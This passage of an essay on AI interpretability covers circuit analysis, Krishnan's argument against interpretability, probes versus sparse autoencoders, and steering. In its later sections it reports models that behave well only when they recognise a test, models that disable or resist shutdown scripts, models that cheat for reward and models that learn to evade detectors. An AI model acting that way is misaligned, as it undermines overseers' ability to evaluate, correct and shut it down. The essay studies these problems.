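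The problem might be smaller in networks that perform more tasks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network of fixed size on several logical tasks at once, though beyond four tasks the change was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps training on more tasks leaves less room for redundancy. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They admit that their networks are very unlike language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

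### Borrowing a theory of the brain

Researchers can also borrow a theory of the brain instead of the methods used to study it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a global workspace in language models. The idea comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed it to explain consciousness. In his theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace" where all of them can use it.

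Whether the comparison explains anything about a language model depends on what we mean by "workspace". In the theory, a workspace has limited capacity, so items must compete to get in, and whatever gets in becomes available for many different tasks. If the word means only a place that many parts can get information from, every transformer has a workspace by design, because each layer adds its results to a shared set of activations that later layers can read. Calling those activations a workspace would then explain nothing about what the model has learned.

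Researchers can test these claims. Suppose a model is given the fact that a woman lives in Paris. If this fact is in a workspace, removing it should affect the model's answers about her language, currency and time zone together. Adding more facts should eventually push it out. Routine tasks that don't need the workspace, such as making a verb agree with its subject, should be unaffected. An untrained transformer is a good comparison because it has the same shared activations. If it also passed, the tests would be detecting the architecture rather than something the model had learned.

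If a model passed and the untrained one failed, the theory would partly explain how the model's parts work together, and it would have helped researchers decide where to look, as Jeffress's hypothesis did for the owl. They would still have to find out how items compete for a place in the workspace and what the other parts do with them. The result also wouldn't show that the model is conscious, because researchers still disagree about whether a global workspace is what makes people conscious.

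## Is understanding the goal, or one means among several?

A researcher might look for a global workspace in a language model simply to find out whether it has one. Most people who ask for explanations of AI have a further purpose. An auditor wants a lender's model to be fair, and a doctor wants to know whether she can rely on a prediction. If they could get these things without understanding the model, they might have no reason to want an explanation.

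### Krishnan's argument

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for something like this conclusion in her 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*. Pedeferri (2021) sets out the steps of her argument in a summary with the same title.

She begins with the terms. If an interpretable system is one that people can understand, we still need to know what they should understand about it. It could be the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it.

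Krishnan argues that we can know how a system reached its output without knowing whether the output is justified, though many people assume otherwise. A description of the neurons firing in someone's brain won't help us judge her answer to a question. Our small loan network A refused the applicant because its neuron for income and savings did not activate. She could know this and still not know whether people like her usually repay. To justify the refusal, the lender needs repayment records.

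Krishnan finally argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. An auditor who suspects sex discrimination can compare approval rates for men and women. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on past cases and have a doctor check its results. Krishnan concludes that we should focus on these goals and use whatever methods achieve them. Interpretability would then not be a separate problem to solve, though she says she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

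I think this is right about goals that we can state and test. But the auditor compares men with women only because she already thought that sex might matter. The model may also penalise anyone who has recently changed address, which could hurt people escaping a violent partner, and she won't test for that unless something makes her suspect it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people need explanations when they can't write down everything they care about. In that situation, it is hard to say what other means could replace explanations.

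### Medicines that nobody understood

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, that we should care more about whether careful tests show a medical AI system to be accurate than about whether doctors can explain its outputs. He compared such systems to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods, but they had good reason to prescribe both because they had evidence that patients got better.

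The later history of aspirin gives some support to both sides. Once pharmacologists learned that aspirin blocks the body's production of certain chemicals, they could look for drugs that relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. But trials showed that one of these drugs, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Knowing the mechanism helped people invent the drug, but only trials could establish whether it was safe.

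Durán and Formanek developed a general theory of this kind for computer simulations. They borrow from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person can trust her eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Similarly, scientists can trust an opaque simulation if they have evidence that it is reliable. They might check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements and with other models, look at the track record of similar simulations, and ask experts.

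Trusting a trained network is harder to justify than trusting a simulation. Programmers usually take a simulation's equations from an established theory, which gives them some reason to expect good results in conditions they haven't tried. A lender's network has no such theory behind it, so the argument for trusting it depends much more on its past performance.

### How much can a test establish?

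A system's past accuracy depends on the conditions in which it was used. Suppose a diagnostic system correctly diagnoses 95% of patients under 65 and 70% of older patients. At a hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, it is right 90% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). At a hospital where only 20% are under 65, the same system is right 75% of the time. The second hospital can work this out in advance if it has separate figures for the two age groups. But accuracy might instead vary with the make of scanner, or with something that nobody recorded.

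Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem to the extent that it hinders two purposes: ensuring that a model generalises, and helping doctors and the model make good decisions together. This is compatible with Krishnan's view that understanding is a means, and it suggests when understanding is worth having. A doctor who knew that the system relied on marks left by one make of scanner would know not to trust it with images from another make. She would still need to know which scanner a new hospital uses, because the change, as in Páez's dataset shift, is in the world rather than in the model.

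Rare failures are also hard to test for. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases will pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million requires about three million.

These figures apply to real use only if the tests resemble it. Unlike drugs, some AI systems can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they are not.

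### A mistake in the file

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason for wanting explanations that doesn't depend on doubts about accuracy. People about whom institutions make important decisions have an interest in what she calls "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to represent and pursue their own interests when dealing with those institutions. They need explanations to plan for future decisions and to hold the institutions to account for past ones.

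A lender's model might reject a woman with a high income because her file wrongly records a default. The model has worked as designed, and it may be highly accurate overall, but she can't correct the mistake unless she finds out that a default counted against her. A young man who hopes to borrow in five years has a different need. He can plan for the loan only if he knows now that a single default will rule him out.

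Krishnan could answer that the explanation is still a means, and that the lender could instead pay someone to check the file of everyone it refuses. That might well catch the mistake, but the woman would depend on someone else to look after her interests, and the point of self-advocacy is that she can do it herself. An explanation is hard to replace for this purpose, though it needn't contain much. She needs to know which facts counted against her, and he needs to know the rule, but neither needs to know anything about hidden neurons.

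### What interpretability research is for

Researchers who study hidden neurons disagree about whether understanding is worth pursuing for its own sake. In a 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Lee Sharkey and colleagues say the field tries to understand the computations behind networks' capabilities *in order to* achieve scientific and engineering goals.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that we urgently need to understand how AI systems work. He describes our ignorance of this as essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He worries that training could produce systems that deceive people or seek power. At the time, he thought there was no solid evidence of this outside artificial settings, but also that researchers had no way to detect deceptive or power-seeking thoughts in a model.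 He hopes for something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In December 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular problems. The team's main concern is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, should turn out well.

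The team now starts with a goal that would contribute to this, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team then chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable task in a current model that should indicate progress. Researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

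One reason for the change is that recent models do things that earlier ones didn't, such as cheating on tasks to get a reward, so there is more to investigate. Another is that full reverse-engineering still seems far off. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but thinks the field should treat it as one approach among several.

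### The autoencoder and the probe

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, had been particularly disappointing. The team had worked on them for much of 2024, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations from a few features. In hindsight, the team didn't know what a given amount of reconstruction error meant for anything people wanted to do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, therefore tried autoencoders on a practical problem, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They trained detectors on the activations of one of Google's Gemma models for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards that weren't in the training data. One detector was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations.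 Others used the autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better on new kinds of prompt, because it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature was enough to classify even the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features could classify those, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

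Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, and measured how far its score fell:

| | Fall on familiar kinds of prompt | Fall on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction had lost some relevant information, and someone who tested it only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

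The autoencoder did help in one way. One of its features separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones suspiciously well, and it turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the linear probe's success. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could detect such patterns about as well.

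This fits what I said about Krishnan's argument. The researchers knew they wanted to detect harmful requests, and a probe was enough for that. Having features they could inspect helped with question marks, which they hadn't thought to look for.

The results are weaker evidence about understanding in general. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. If autoencoders do as badly on real networks, they give us little understanding, so their failure as detectors doesn't show that understanding is of little use.

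### A model that recognises tests

Google DeepMind's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing misbehaviour tests on the model, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was behaving well in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations during the tests, to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

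A simplified example shows how this method, called *steering*, can mislead. Suppose two numbers describe the model's state, the first for how strongly it represents that it is being tested and the second for how cautious it is. If a prompt about testing produces the state (5, 3) and a prompt about ordinary use produces (1, 2), the difference is (4, 1). Subtracting this from the state (4, 3) leaves (0, 2). This removes the model's representation of being tested, but it also makes the model less cautious, which alone might cause it to misbehave.

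Google DeepMind's team mentions a similar possibility. It doubts this explains the Claude result, but thinks researchers should check for it. It also calls current alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The 8% is still good evidence that nobody should have relied on the 0%.

Researchers could use steering, like aspirin, without knowing in any detail how it worked. The team stresses that one pair of prompts was enough to find the direction, and that autoencoders did no better despite years of effort.

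But the team still tries to understand models. In another project, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour without examining the model's neurons. The explanation may not extend to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this clarification.

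### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original goal. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but presents the essay as a personal opinion. In one argument, Gao compares interpretability to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and slowly build up a picture that may be wrong. She can also use a debugger to look at what the program is actually doing, and often discover that she had been making false assumptions. Gao thinks we will need something like a debugger when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for instance when it may be scheming.

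Gao's other main argument is that if we don't know why a safety method works, we can't tell when it will stop working. Steering may succeed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fail with a later model that recognises tests in some other way. Someone who understood why it worked would have a better chance of predicting the failure.

Gao also argues that ambitious research has made measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour in a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models with few connections, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Gao admits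 that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

One reader of the essay objected that full understanding is impossible because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The reader argued that looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't help, since something elsewhere in the model might change the answer. The reader also couldn't see how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao accepts partial answers backed by good evidence.

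Both sides treat understanding as a means to safety and accept that they will have to work with partial understanding. I think they still disagree, but only about how much understanding is worth waiting for. Another reader gave a reason for wanting more. If developers train a model against a detector for bad behaviour, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving better. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and might help developers fix the cause of the bad behaviour.

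### Judging research by what people do with it

In May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed a standard for the whole field of interpretability in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research *actionable* if its insights inform or guide actions with aims outside interpretability. They define actions as decisions that people would not otherwise have taken.

They grade research on how concrete the proposed action is and how well researchers have tested it. If researchers study our lender's model and say only that their findings "could make lending fairer", their proposal is neither concrete nor tested. A recommendation to remove a particular input is concrete, and it is also tested if the researchers remove that input and measure who gets loans and who repays before and after.

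Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as changing the prompt or retraining the model, as well as with each other. This would put Krishnan's point about other means into practice. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and retraining often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

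Taken literally, their definition excludes some research that is worth doing. Suppose an auditor intends to approve the lender's model unless she finds discrimination. She studies it carefully, finds none and approves it. By their definition the study wasn't actionable, because she would have made the same decision without it. But it was worth doing, because she would have decided differently if she had found discrimination. It would be better to ask whether the research *could* have changed a decision.

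A study can also lead to a good decision by accident. A developer may remove a neuron because they think it detects foreign names, and find that the model then treats foreigners more fairly. But the neuron may have detected missing postcodes instead. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by asking that interventions have the predicted effects and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The developer could also change the names and postcodes separately to see which the neuron responds to.

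### Curiosity

Orgad and colleagues don't require every study to be immediately useful. They acknowledge Bau's argument in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the pragmatic turn that draws on the history of Venetian glassmaking. As they summarise it, we need research driven by curiosity because we can't yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. A critic of the Google DeepMind essay made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world.

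Successful examples may make curiosity look like a better guide than it is, because we remember Newton's mechanics more than his years of alchemy. Google DeepMind's team thinks some of the field should do open-ended research, but that too many researchers already prefer it. It advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a testable prediction. Lindsey's team works more loosely. Its steering project began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in ordinary use.

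All these arguments defend curiosity because it may lead to something useful. To see whether it has any other value, suppose we could meet every practical aim without understanding the models. The lender has a guarantee that its decisions are accurate and fair, applicants get reliable advice and can correct their files, and no system deceives anyone. The applicant would have little to complain about, but a scientist could still want to know how the network turns three facts about a person into a decision. Krishnan's argument doesn't apply to her, because only understanding the network would satisfy her.

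A false but useful account might help a developer, but it would leave the scientist mistaken about what she wanted to know. She may also care which of two methods a network uses for addition, even if both always give the right answer. But curiosity gives her a weaker claim to an explanation from other people. A stranger who merely finds a lender's decision interesting can't demand that the lender explain it, as the woman with the mistake in her file can.

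Chess may be our closest real example. Programs have played better than any human for many years, and anyone who wants a good move can get one from a program. Orgad and colleagues describe research by Schut and colleagues, who looked inside the program AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't have and taught some of them to grandmasters. The grandmasters may hope to win more games with these concepts, but they also learned something about chess that they couldn't have learned from a list of the program's moves.
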